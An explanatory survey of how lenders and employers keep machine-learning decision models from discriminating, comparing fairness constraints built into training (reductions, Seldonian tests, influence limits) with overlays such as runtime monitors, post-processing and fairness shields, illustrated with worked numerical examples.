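# Compliance overlays and built-in constraints for machine-learning systems that must not discriminate

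## What the two approaches are, and what counts as a discriminatory factor

Banks, employers and advertisers use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and who sees an advertisement. A training procedure fits each model to past cases, such as earlier borrowers and whether they repaid, and the organisation then applies the model to new people. Anti-discrimination law covers these decisions just as it covers a loan officer's. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 binds lenders. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, lists race, sex, age, national origin and marital status among the characteristics that the act covers. Researchers use the term "protected attribute" for a characteristic on which the law forbids an organisation to base its decisions.

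An organisation that wants its model to respect the ban can use a built-in constraint or a compliance overlay. A built-in constraint is a condition on discrimination that the training procedure must satisfy while it fits the model. A compliance overlay is a second algorithm, attached to a model that was trained or bought without such a condition, which observes the model's decisions and either reports on them or changes them. (Researchers do not generally use the phrase "compliance overlay"; their work appears under the names runtime monitoring, post-processing and fairness shields.) An overlay is useful to a lender that bought its model from a vendor, because the lender often cannot retrain it. Whether an overlay can do the same job as a built-in constraint depends on exactly what the ban forbids.

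### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

Take a lender whose model approves or rejects loan applications. The instruction "do not discriminate by race" could mean at least three things to the people who build it:

1. The model must not take the protected attribute as an input.
2. The model must not rely on proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about the protected attribute. A postcode in a segregated city is the usual example.
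3. The model must not produce unequal results for the groups.

Anyone can check the first requirement by reading the list of inputs, but it is the weakest of the three. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call the idea behind it "fairness through unawareness" and reject it, because a model can usually predict the omitted attribute from other inputs.

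A small example with made-up numbers shows the problem. In group A, 80% of applicants live in the north of a city and 20% in the south. In group B it is the other way round. The model's only input is the area, and it approves 60% of applicants from the north and 40% from the south. The approval rates of the two groups are then:

- Group A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
- Group B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

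Within both the north and the south, members of A and B have the same chance of a loan. The whole difference of 12 percentage points comes from where people live. It equals the difference in residence multiplied by the difference in approval rates between the two areas: (0.8 − 0.2) × (60 − 40) = 12. Deleting the protected attribute would change nothing, since the model never had it. The difference disappears only if the same share of each group lives in the north, or if the model stops distinguishing north from south.

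The second requirement forbids the area as well, but it is hard to know where to stop. If the two groups are equally large, someone who knows only an applicant's area can guess the group correctly four times out of five. With three inputs that are each this accurate and are independent of one another within each group, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Much weaker signals also add up. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many. They argue that if a model used the protected attribute and the modeller then removes it, retraining will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining inputs, producing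 essentially the same rule as before.

Taken strictly, the second requirement would allow only inputs that jointly carry no information about the group. That would make approval rates equal, because a rule applied to identically distributed inputs approves both groups equally often. But income, employment and credit history would probably all fail this test, and without them a lender would have little basis for its decisions. So any usable version of the requirement needs a person to decide which proxies are acceptable (income, perhaps, because it bears on repayment). An algorithm can measure how much an input reveals about race, but it can't determine whether the lender has a good enough reason to use that input.

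The third requirement concerns only results, and a model can meet it while breaking the other two. A lender can equalise approval rates by setting a different cut-off score for each group, but doing so uses the protected attribute. Approval rates will also be equal if the effects of two proxies happen to cancel out. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification). Very roughly, disparate treatment corresponds to the first requirement and disparate impact to the third.

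### Two measures of unequal results

The simplest measure of unequal results is the approval gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In the example it is 12 points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity, though organisations and researchers usually allow some tolerance. Some prefer a ratio, which in the example is 44/56, or about 0.79. This is just short of the four-fifths guideline for US employers, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) quote when they define the measure in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*.

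Hardt, Price and Srebro, building on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, make two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it while selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Barocas and his co-authors point out that the carelessly chosen borrowers or employees then do worse, which gives their group a bad track record. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out a perfect model, one that approves exactly those people who will repay.

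Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like. It requires two equalities:

- Among applicants who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group (equal true-positive rates).
- Among applicants who would default, the model approves the same share of each group (equal false-positive rates).

A perfect model always passes, because in every group it approves 100% of the applicants who would repay and 0% of those who would not. Hardt and his co-authors also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay.

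Two models can have the same approval rates even though only one satisfies equalized odds. Suppose that 56% of group A and 44% of group B would repay, and that a perfect model approves exactly those people. The approval gap is 12 points, and equalized odds holds. Now take the model whose only input is the area, and suppose that within each group, the people who would repay are split between north and south in the same proportions as those who would not. That model approves 56% of the people in A who would repay and 44% of those in B, and the same percentages of those who would not. The approval gap is again 12 points, but equalized odds fails both for people who would repay and for people who would not.

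Equalized odds is hard to check because the lender has to know who would have repaid, and it normally finds that out only for the people it approved. Barocas and his co-authors also discuss an objection to the criterion itself. When repayment rates differ between groups, the most accurate model generally has different error rates in each, so forcing the rates together makes the model worse for some group than it needed to be. They reply that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, and that reporting them gives the lender a reason to collect better data. They concede that the recorded outcome may itself reflect past injustice, in which case they say that neither satisfying equalized odds nor training a model on that outcome does any good.

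### Where each design intervenes

**Constraint in training.** Agarwal and colleagues search the available models for the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data while keeping the approval gap, or the differences in equalized odds, within a chosen tolerance. Their algorithm trains an ordinary classifier repeatedly. Whenever the current model exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm raises the penalty on the kind of decision responsible before the next round. The final classifier draws at random among the models from successive rounds. In the north-south example, a tolerance of 2 points would force the model to nearly ignore the area. It could approve 51% in the north and 48% in the south, which leaves a gap of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points.

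The training data must record each person's protected attribute, because the procedure needs it to compute the gap it limits. The constraint applies only during training, so the trained model can decide on new applicants without the attribute. Agarwal and colleagues count this as a main advantage over methods that correct a finished model.

A **passive monitor** is an overlay that measures and raises alarms but changes no decision. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built one in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* and tested it on a simulated bank. To track the approval gap, their monitor needs only each applicant's group and the bank's decision, not credit scores. After every application, it outputs an interval for the gap and a confidence level for that interval. Each update took less than a millisecond. To track equal opportunity, the monitor would also need to know who repaid.

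A monitor needs no knowledge of the model. An earlier paper from the same group, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), argues that monitors therefore suit a trusted third party, which could run one without seeing how the lender built its system. The protected attribute can be collected after the decision, for example in a later survey, because the decision doesn't depend on the monitor's output. The drawback is that the lender has already turned people down by the time the monitor raises an alarm. The software is also new. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) found that the available monitoring tools had critical shortcomings for credit and hiring decisions, and wrote their own. They present such monitoring as a way to establish the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

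**Correcting overlay.** Here the second algorithm alters the model's output before it takes effect. In the version that Hardt, Price and Srebro propose, the final decision depends on two things only, the model's output and the applicant's group, possibly with some randomness added. To design the rule for equalized odds, the lender needs data that link the model's outputs, group membership and actual repayment. After that it needs only the output and the group of each new applicant. (A rule that targets the approval gap does not need repayment data.)

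In the running example such an overlay could close the gap in several ways:

- It could approve about 21% of the group B applicants whom the model rejected, chosen at random, which lifts B from 44% to 56%.
- It could reject about 21% of the group A applicants whom the model approved, which lowers A to 44%. This is levelling down: the gap closes because the better-off group loses, and nobody gains.
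- It could do about half of each and bring both groups to 50%.

All three end with a gap of zero, so a lender cannot choose among them using the measure alone. All three also give people from the same area different chances of a loan depending on their group, which was not true before the correction.

Hardt and his co-authors fix their rule once, before the lender uses it. A fairness shield works during use, and its response to one applicant depends on what happened to earlier applicants. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that its shields could count as post-processing but intervene during deployment, whereas the established methods modify a decision-maker once beforehand. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) give the example of a company in a bilingual country that hires a customer-service team one candidate at a time, under a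 rule that the numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 10% of the team. For each candidate, the shield receives the language group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overriding it, which is higher for clear-cut candidates than for borderline ones. The shield then makes the final decision. Its designers compute it in advance so that the limit holds at the end of the hiring round and the expected total penalty is as low as possible.

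A shield limits the gap between groups in the decisions the company actually makes, whereas a constraint in training limits the gap the model tends to produce. The two gaps can differ because a model with identical approval probabilities for both groups can still, by chance, approve noticeably more of one group in a particular month.

| Design | When it needs the protected attribute | When it needs repayment outcomes | When it acts |
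|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in constraint | In the training data | In the training data | Before the first decision |
| Passive monitor | For each decision it counts, possibly afterwards | Only for equalized odds or equal opportunity | After decisions, by warning |
| Correcting overlay with a fixed rule | When the lender designs the rule, and for every applicant | When the lender designs a rule for equalized odds | On each decision, before it takes effect |
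| Fairness shield | For every applicant | Only for measures that use outcomes | On each decision, in light of earlier ones |

An organisation can combine the two approaches. A lender could train a model under a constraint and still run a monitor, and a shield has less to correct when the model is already close to the limit.

### The proposal for "AI Guardians"

The idea of using a second program to keep the first one legal is older than the work on monitors and shields. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) proposed dividing AI programs into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which check them and which they called AI Guardians. They argued that human auditors need the help of such programs because operational programs make many choices on their own, people cannot follow the steps behind those choices, and the programs keep learning after release,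 so checking them before release is not enough.

The Etzionis' main example of discrimination is a thought experiment in which African American applicants sue a bank over a disproportionate number of refusals. The bank answers that a program has made the decisions for three years, and that it told the supplier not to use race or any surrogate for race, such as zip code. But the plaintiffs show that the program refused some African American applicants whose credit scores were as good as, or better than, those of white applicants it approved. The court cannot establish why. Someone may have instructed the programmers to use race, or the program may have learned from the data that race could stand in for class, education and geography. An expert witness could not determine the cause by examining the program, so the Etzionis suggest an "AI Interrogator" that could.

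The bank had asked for the first two of the three requirements, and the plaintiffs' evidence is about results. It compares people with equal credit scores, so it shows neither an approval gap nor a failure of equalized odds. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the credit score is itself a fair measure.

A companion article of the same year, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* in Communications of the ACM, adds a real case. In 2015 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute found that Google showed advertisements for highly paid executive jobs more often to users whom its algorithm took to be men. Google denied any intentional discrimination and attributed the effect to advertisers' preferences. The Etzionis argue that an outside group would need an AI monitoring system to verify this explanation. They also describe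 other guardians, including auditors, monitors that accompany a learning system, and enforcers that act when their warnings have no effect. They think a guardian need not be smarter than the program it oversees, just as a household circuit breaker can protect wiring far more complex than itself.

This was a call for research, without an algorithm or experiment, and it asks for much more than the later monitors deliver. The interrogator is meant to find out *why* the bank's program discriminates. A monitor that receives only groups, decisions and outcomes cannot do that, however long it runs. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that situations calling for different intuitive judgements of fairness can produce identical statistics of this kind, in which case no test based on those statistics can tell them apart. The circuit breaker is also a doubtful comparison, because engineers agree on how much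 current is too much for a wire, whereas someone has to choose how to measure discrimination and what level sets off the alarm.

On who guards the guardians, the Etzionis admit, "We have no new answer to this question." They offer only an easy-to-find off-switch that gives people ultimate control over both operational and oversight programs. The companion article gives final authority to the people who build and employ the systems, on the ground that society will hold them responsible. A lender may therefore control the guardian that supervises it, unless a court or regulator runs that guardian, which the Etzionis also foresee.

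### How precisely a number of decisions reveals the gap

Whoever runs an overlay can examine only a limited number of decisions, so chance alone will produce some gap. They can use standard statistics to calculate how much of a gap to allow for.

Suppose there are *n* decisions in each group, each independent of the others, and that the model's true approval rate for the group stays fixed. Hoeffding's inequality, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives in its general form, then says that the observed rate misses the true one by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To be 95% sure about both groups at once, allow each of them half of the 5% chance of error:

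2·exp(−2nε²) = 0.025, and therefore ε = √(ln 80 / (2n)).

The 80 is 2 divided by 0.025. The chance that at least one of the two rates is off by more than ε is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. If neither is, the observed gap is off by at most 2ε, with the worst case occurring when one rate is too high and the other is too low. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (2020) uses the same steps to certify that a model's gap is below a given limit.

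With 1,000 decisions per group, ε is about 4.7 points, so an observed gap of 12 points means a true gap between 2.6 and 21.4. With 10,000 per group, the range narrows to roughly 9 to 15. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many decisions. The uncertainty is larger for equalized odds, because *n* is then only the number of applicants in each group who would repay (or who would default), which is smaller than the group's total.

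The formula is cautious, and other methods often give somewhat narrower ranges from the same data. But it is not cautious enough for a monitor, because it covers only a single check, made after a number of decisions fixed beforehand. Someone who checks after every decision and waits for an alarming figure is more likely to see one by chance. For this reason, Henzinger and colleagues also offer a version of their monitor with wider intervals that hold simultaneously at all times. The formula also assumes that the true approval rate stays fixed during the period, so it does not allow for drift, a change after training in the people or conditions the model is applied to.

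## Theory: what a constraint in training can guarantee

For a lender that limits the approval gap, training under a built-in constraint means solving this problem:

minimise error(*h*) subject to gap(*h*) ≤ tolerance,

where *h* ranges over the models that the procedure could produce. The lender wants both quantities to be small among future applicants, but it can compute them only for the past applicants in its data. So a model can meet the limit in training and exceed it in use, even if the new applicants are just like the old ones. Any guarantee has to put a bound on that excess.

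### The reductions method, step by step

Agarwal and colleagues call their procedure a reduction because it turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems, which existing software can solve. Their constraint limits how far each group's approval rate may be from the overall rate. With two equally large groups, this distance is half the approval gap, so a lender that will accept a gap of 5 percentage points sets a tolerance of 2.5 points.

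Each limit has a multiplier, a number that sets the price of exceeding it. Two groups give four limits, because either group's rate can be too high or too low. The algorithm starts with equal multipliers and repeats four steps:

1. It turns the multipliers into a surcharge or discount for approving each person in the training data. Approving someone from the group with the higher approval rate costs extra, and approving someone from the other group costs less.
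2. It fits a model that minimises the total cost of errors, surcharges and discounts. (Researchers call this cost-sensitive classification.)
3. It measures the new model's approval rates, then puts more weight on the limits that the model exceeds and less on the others.
4. It averages the models from all rounds, and stops once neither a different model nor different multipliers would gain more than a small amount ν.

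The procedure amounts to a game in which one player chooses models to lower the objective and the other chooses multipliers to raise it. Over many rounds, their average choices approach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

To see what the surcharges do, suppose the north-south lender's two groups are equally large, and that it now uses other inputs besides area, which reveal nothing further about an applicant's group. A wrong decision has a loss of 1. In one round, approving a member of group A carries a surcharge of 0.2, and approving a member of group B a discount of 0.2. Since 80% of northern applicants belong to A, the average surcharge in the north is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. In the south there is an average discount of 0.12. If a northern applicant will repay with probability *p*, the expected loss is *p* for rejecting them and (1 − *p*)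 + 0.12 for approving them, so approval has the lower loss only if *p* is above 0.56. In the south the threshold is 0.44. The model has become stricter with northerners, using area as a proxy for group to close the gap. This use of a proxy matters for the comparison with influence constraints below.

Drawing one of the averaged models at random for each applicant can keep the gap small while still using the available information, which no fixed rule can do in the example where the area is the only input. That example has just four fixed rules: approve everyone, nobody, only the north or only the south. The last two have a gap of 60 points, and the first two ignore the area. A lender that uses the north-only rule 3% of the time, approves everyone 48% of the time and approves nobody 49% of the time gets the rates of 51% and 48% mentioned earlier, with a gap of 1.8 points. However, two identical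 applicants can receive different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps one fixed model, which may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit.

The procedure treats the underlying training software as a black box. The version in the Fairlearn library needs only software that can fit a model and make predictions, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on bias-reduction methods.

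### How far the gap can exceed the tolerance

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final classifier satisfies

distance on new data ≤ tolerance + (1 + 2ν)/*B* + sampling error,

where "distance" is the distance between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, and *B* is a cap on the sum of the multipliers. The middle term comes from stopping the game early, and more computing can make it as small as the lender likes. With *B* = 100 and ν = 0.01 it is about 1 point. In the worst case the theorem then allows for about 2.6 billion rounds, but the algorithm checks after every round whether it can stop. Agarwal and colleagues ran it on data sets of up to 60,420 people, so in practice it must finish far sooner.

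More computation can't reduce the sampling error. For most families of models, this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people in the group, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest group. For equalized odds, the relevant number is smaller because it includes only the group members with the same true outcome.

The theorem is of little use as a certificate. Take 10,000 people in each of two groups and a confidence of 95%. The proof then requires the lender to loosen the tolerance on the training data by at least

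(2 + √(ln 320 / 2)) × (1/√10,000 + 1/√20,000) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points, and by more if the family of models is flexible. That is no help to someone who wants a tolerance of 2.5. The allowance is so large because the procedure uses the same data to choose the model and to measure its gap, so the proof has to cover every model that it might have chosen. What the theorem does establish is that the excess shrinks towards zero as the data grow, and that the classifier is then nearly as accurate as any that respects the limit.

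*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reductions method to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approve, refuse or refer to a loan officer, and to several fairness constraints at once. The extended method keeps the original convergence guarantee. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also bounds the excess for more than two outcomes. For lenders that want a gap of exactly zero, *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) supplies a theory in which the remaining error depends on the flexibility of the model, the amount of data and the difficulty of the constraint. According to the paper, earlier guarantees for constrained learning with flexible models held only for limits with some tolerance.

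Some methods replace the limit with a penalty. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives guarantees for a procedure that minimises (1 − λ) × error + λ × unfairness. The lender has to choose λ without being able to tell in advance what gap it will produce, so a limit of 5 points is easier to state and defend.

### Seldonian algorithms: test the model before releasing it

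In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a more direct guarantee. The user states a limit and an acceptable risk δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(the model it returns exceeds the limit) ≤ δ.

A Seldonian algorithm, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, keeps the probability of returning a model that exceeds a set limit on discrimination to at most a chosen value, δ. This probability describes how results vary across possible data sets, since any particular model either exceeds the limit or doesn't. If a lender set δ to 5% and repeated the whole procedure on many fresh data sets, at most about one run in twenty would return a model that exceeds the limit.

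Their basic algorithm works as follows:

1. **Split.** It divides the data at random, in their regression example 20% for the search and 80% for the test.
2. **Search.** Using only the first part, it looks for the most accurate model that it expects to pass the test. It errs on the side of caution here, and in one version doubles the margin that the test will demand.
3. **Test.** It applies this candidate to the second part and calculates an upper confidence bound on the gap.
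4. **Return.** If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Splitting the data matters because a search tends to favour models whose gap looks small by luck. Testing the chosen model on data not used in the search removes this bias. The test also needs far less data than the theorem for the reductions method, because it has to cover only one model.

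Suppose the limit is 5 points and the candidate shows a gap of 2 points on the held-out data. That leaves 3 points for sampling error, or 1.5 for each group. The calculation at the end of the previous section gave ε = √(ln 80 / (2*n*)) at 95% confidence. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 80 / (2 × 0.015²) ≈ 9,738 held-out decisions per group.

These are the candidate's decisions on past applicants, so nobody has to be turned down to produce them. The number depends heavily on how close the observed gap is to the limit:

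| Observed gap | Held-out decisions needed per group to certify a gap of at most 5 points |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,506 |
| 2 points | 9,738 |
| 3 points | 21,911 |
| 4 points | 87,641 |

With two equally large groups and an 80% share for the test, the second row requires 24,345 past applications in total. If one group makes up a tenth of applicants, the total rises to about 122,000.

Other tests need less data. Thomas and colleagues pair members of the two groups and bound the average difference within pairs, which would take 8,198 pairs here. Their "quasi-Seldonian" versions, which use Student's t-test, would need only about 2,135 pairs when approval rates are near 50%, but the 5% risk is only approximate because the t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution.

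The first test is very cautious. With 9,738 decisions per group and approval rates near 50%, the observed gap typically differs from the true one by about 0.7 points. A model with a true gap of 5 points would pass only if its observed gap were 2 or less, which would happen less than once in 10,000 attempts. A model with a true gap of 2 would fail about half the time, so a lender that wants to pass reliably needs either more data or a model with a gap well below 2.

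Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept this difference within 0.05. In a second experiment, they predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only their own algorithms reliably satisfied all five. Fairlearn, which implements the reductions method, and another established method each produced unfair models under at least one definition. The theory gives reason to expect this, since those methods enforce their limits on the training data and run no separate test.

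An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore adds a second requirement, consistency: if an acceptable model exists, the probability of returning one must approach 1 as the amount of data grows. The algorithm may return no solution because it has too little data or because no model can meet the user's requirements, for example when two definitions of fairness conflict. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the organisation should then keep its existing way of deciding. That helps only if the existing way is acceptable, which it is not at a lender whose loan officers already discriminate.

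*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a further limitation of Seldonian algorithms, which can certify the models they return but can't regulate models that somebody else has trained. This applies to the whole procedure but not to the test, which is valid wherever the candidate came from. A lender could therefore run the test on a vendor's model, but if the model failed, the lender could only reject it, having no way to search for a better one.

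### Limiting a factor's influence instead of the results

The methods so far limit results but not how training achieves them. An alternative is to limit how much the protected attribute influences the decision. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) aim to remove that influence without changing the influence of the other inputs.

Suppose a lender trains a model on the decisions of past loan officers, who approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B and paid no attention to the area. If the lender trains with the group as an input, the model reproduces the discrimination openly. If it deletes the group first, the model sees only that officers approved more northerners, because most northerners belong to A:

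- North: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%
- South: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

The area now has an effect of 12 points, although the officers never used it. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination and compare it with redlining, which means refusing loans to people from particular neighbourhoods.

Their remedy has two steps. The lender first trains a model *f*(*x*, *z*) with the protected attribute *z* included, so that the attribute, and not its proxies, absorbs the effect of past discrimination. It then averages the attribute out:

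*h*(*x*) = Σ P(*z*) × *f*(*x*, *z*),

where P(*z*) is each group's share of the population. In the example, with equally large groups, everyone gets 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%, in the north and the south alike. The new model no longer needs an applicant's group. To measure success, Grabowicz and colleagues use the marginal direct effect: the average change in the output when one switches the attribute and draws the other inputs from the whole population. It is 20 points for the loan officers and zero for the averaged model.

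An approval gap can remain even when group membership has zero influence on the model. If the officers had also favoured the north, for whatever reason, the averaged model would still favour it, and group A would still do better. A constraint on the approval gap would suppress that difference too. Which behaviour is right depends on whether the area is a legitimate ground for the decision.

Constraints on results can also lead a model to favor or penalize people for a characteristic that is irrelevant to the decision. In one simulation, Grabowicz and colleagues generated decisions that depended on a single input, which was correlated with the protected attribute. A second input had no bearing on the decisions. As they strengthened the correlation between the second input and the protected attribute, models trained with the reductions method relied more on the second input. It offset the effect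 of the first, so the model could use the first more heavily and still satisfy the constraint.

On three real data sets about reoffending, credit and income, most of the competing methods had smaller approval gaps than the averaged model. But they either used the protected attribute or shifted influence among the inputs most correlated with it, and they were significantly less accurate. The accuracy result deserves some caution, because if the recorded decisions are discriminatory, a model that predicts them accurately may be reproducing the discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues had exaggerated the racial bias in the reoffending data by removing 500 African-American defendants who did not reoffend. They also tested only simple logistic models.

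The method assumes that no unmeasured factor distorts the estimated effects and that the permitted inputs are free of discrimination. The data can't confirm either assumption. If discrimination has lowered some applicants' salaries, the lender must first correct the salaries in the same way. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a company could skip this step, on purpose or by mistake, and still present its model as fair.

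Averaging over the protected attribute is classified as post-processing because it happens after training, but it works only if the model was trained with that attribute. If a vendor trained the model without race, the weights of the proxies already include the effect of race, and averaging can't remove it. An overlay added later can't supply the missing training step.

### Choosing among models that are about equally accurate

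Both kinds of constraint act inside a single training procedure. A lender can also train many models and compare them. Models with nearly the same accuracy often decide differently about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. For example, one model might rely on the area and another on the length of employment. Both might make the same number of errors, but the first might have an approval gap of 12 points and the second a gap of 3. The second is then a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

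To run the search, the lender varies the inputs, the settings or the random starting point, discards every model below a chosen level of accuracy, and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups. Constrained training can produce the candidate models, because each tolerance yields a different compromise between accuracy and the gap. An outside monitor ran a similar search on the lending model of Upstart, an online lender.

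The accuracy lost by reducing disparity varies between data sets. Agarwal and colleagues found that error rates differed much less than disparities did across the methods they compared, and that almost all the methods reduced disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. On a Dutch census data set, however, the relative increase in errors was larger. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) reported a large loss of accuracy on data about violent crime in US communities. The most accurate model was wrong 12% of the time, and the one with no measured unfairness was wrong 21% of the time. Always predicting "low crime" would have been wrong 30% of the time. A lender therefore has to look for multiplicity in its own data, and failing to find an alternative doesn't prove that none exists, since no search covers every possible model.

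Searching through many models also weakens the guarantee, because the smallest observed gap is likely to be partly due to chance. Thomas and colleagues point out that if each model has a chance δ of wrongly appearing safe, the chance that a search ends with an unsafe model can be as high as δ multiplied by the number of models. With 100 models and δ = 5%, that product exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To correct for this, the lender can divide the risk among the models. In the earlier example, it would then need ln 8,000 / (2 × 0.015²) ≈ 19,972 held-out decisions per group instead of 9,738, only about twice as many, to test 100 models instead of one. Or it can choose a model on one set of data and test only that model on another. The same problem arises if a lender gets "No Solution Found", adjusts something and tries again on the same held-out data.

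### Groups that the constraint does not name

A guarantee covers only the measure and the groups in the constraint. A model with a certified approval gap can still violate equalized odds, as the examples in the previous section showed. The choice of groups is just as important. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population in which race (black or white) and sex are independent and evenly split, and a model that approves every black man and white woman but rejects every black woman and white man. The model approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for both race and sex.

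For two yes-or-no attributes, the solution is to constrain all four combinations. But *d* such attributes produce 2^*d* combinations, over a thousand for ten attributes. Kearns and colleagues show that the main obstacle is computing time rather than the amount of data, as long as one accepts weaker guarantees for small subgroups. They prove that checking a model for discrimination against any subgroup in a large class is as hard as a learning problem for which, in the worst case, no efficient method exists. This difficulty applies to auditors and monitors as well as training procedures.

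The worst case need not arise, and ordinary learning methods often find the badly treated subgroups. Kearns and colleagues therefore train with a second algorithm, the Auditor, which searches in every round for the subgroup with the largest violation. The training procedure then incurs a penalty for that subgroup. On the crime data, which covered 1,994 communities and 18 race-related attributes, this produced the range of models described above. The result is limited because Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training data, and because their measure multiplies each difference in error rates by the subgroup's share of the population, which allows large differences in small subgroups.

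In practice, protecting each attribute separately is often not enough. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) reports a test of the reductions method with constraints on single attributes. The method did well on those attributes, but on three of four data sets it did much worse on subgroups than a method that constrained the subgroups directly. Constraining only subgroups can also leave gaps on single attributes. Exactly equal rates in every subgroup would imply equal rates for each attribute, but methods have to ignore or discount subgroups with very few members. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) constructs a case in which the subgroup measure looks acceptable despite a gap of 40 points on a single attribute, and recommends constraining both subgroups and single attributes.

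### Applicants who do not resemble the training data

Agarwal's and Thomas's bounds assume that new applicants come from the same population as the data. If that population drifts, the guarantees no longer apply, however large the held-out sample was.

A model might approve 40% of applicants as a baseline, adding 20 percentage points for living in the north and another 20 for belonging to a credit union. In group A, 80% live in the north and 20% are members, while in group B, 20% live in the north and 80% are members. Both groups have an approval rate of 60%, so the model passes any test of the approval gap. If membership in group B falls to 50% a few years later, B's approval rate drops to 54% and a gap of 6 points opens, even though the model and the group sizes haven't changed. By contrast, a model that approves 51% of applicants in the north and 48% in the south can never have a gap of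 more than 3 points, wherever people move. Both models satisfied their constraint at the start, so the certificate doesn't distinguish the one that balances two proxies against each other from the one that barely uses them.

Some guarantees allow for limited drift. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian test to cases in which some subgroups become more or less common after training. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the method needs the subgroups' future shares, either exactly or within a range, and tests the candidate model against them. Suppose a model approves 55% of the younger members of group B and 35% of the older ones. If the lender knows only that the younger share will be between 40% and 60%, B's approval rate will be between 43% and 47%, and the model must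 pass at the worst point in that range. Giguere and colleagues tried a t-test version on university entrance exam data, where it avoided unfair results under such shifts and existing methods did not.

The guarantee in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) holds for a range of protected-group shares, so it requires no forecast of the future mix. It assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same. Under that assumption, if a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap stays at 40 points whatever their shares of applicants, though the overall approval rate changes. Changing shares do affect limits on each group's distance from the overall rate, such as those of Agarwal and colleagues. With two groups of equal size and a gap of 5 points, each group is 2.5 points from the overall rate. If one group shrinks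 to a tenth of applicants, its distance grows to 4.5 points, and the model can exceed a limit it used to meet.

Neither extension covers the credit-union example if the lender does not list membership among the characteristics whose shares may change. Neither covers a recession that lowers incomes within every subgroup. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) offers more general bounds, but they require a limit on the size of the shift, which the lender cannot get from the training data. Researchers have measured how much real shifts widen the gaps of constrained models, but a lender can learn how much a shift widens its own model's gaps only by observing the model's decisions after release.

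## Theory: what a monitor can detect, and how soon

A passive monitor can detect some kinds of violation from a single decision, but others only from hundreds or thousands of decisions, which can take a long time to accumulate.

### What a single decision can reveal

A program that screens applications before they reach the model can enforce a ban on an input such as race by rejecting any application that contains a field for it. Each check involves only one application and gives a certain answer.

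Testing whether the model relies on an attribute takes two queries. The tester submits an application, changes only the attribute, and submits it again. A different decision proves that the model relies on the attribute, but an unchanged decision shows only that the change made no difference for that applicant. A classifier from the reductions method picks its rule at random, so the tester has to hold the draw fixed or repeat the queries many times. The test doesn't work on the north-south lender's model, which has no race field to change.

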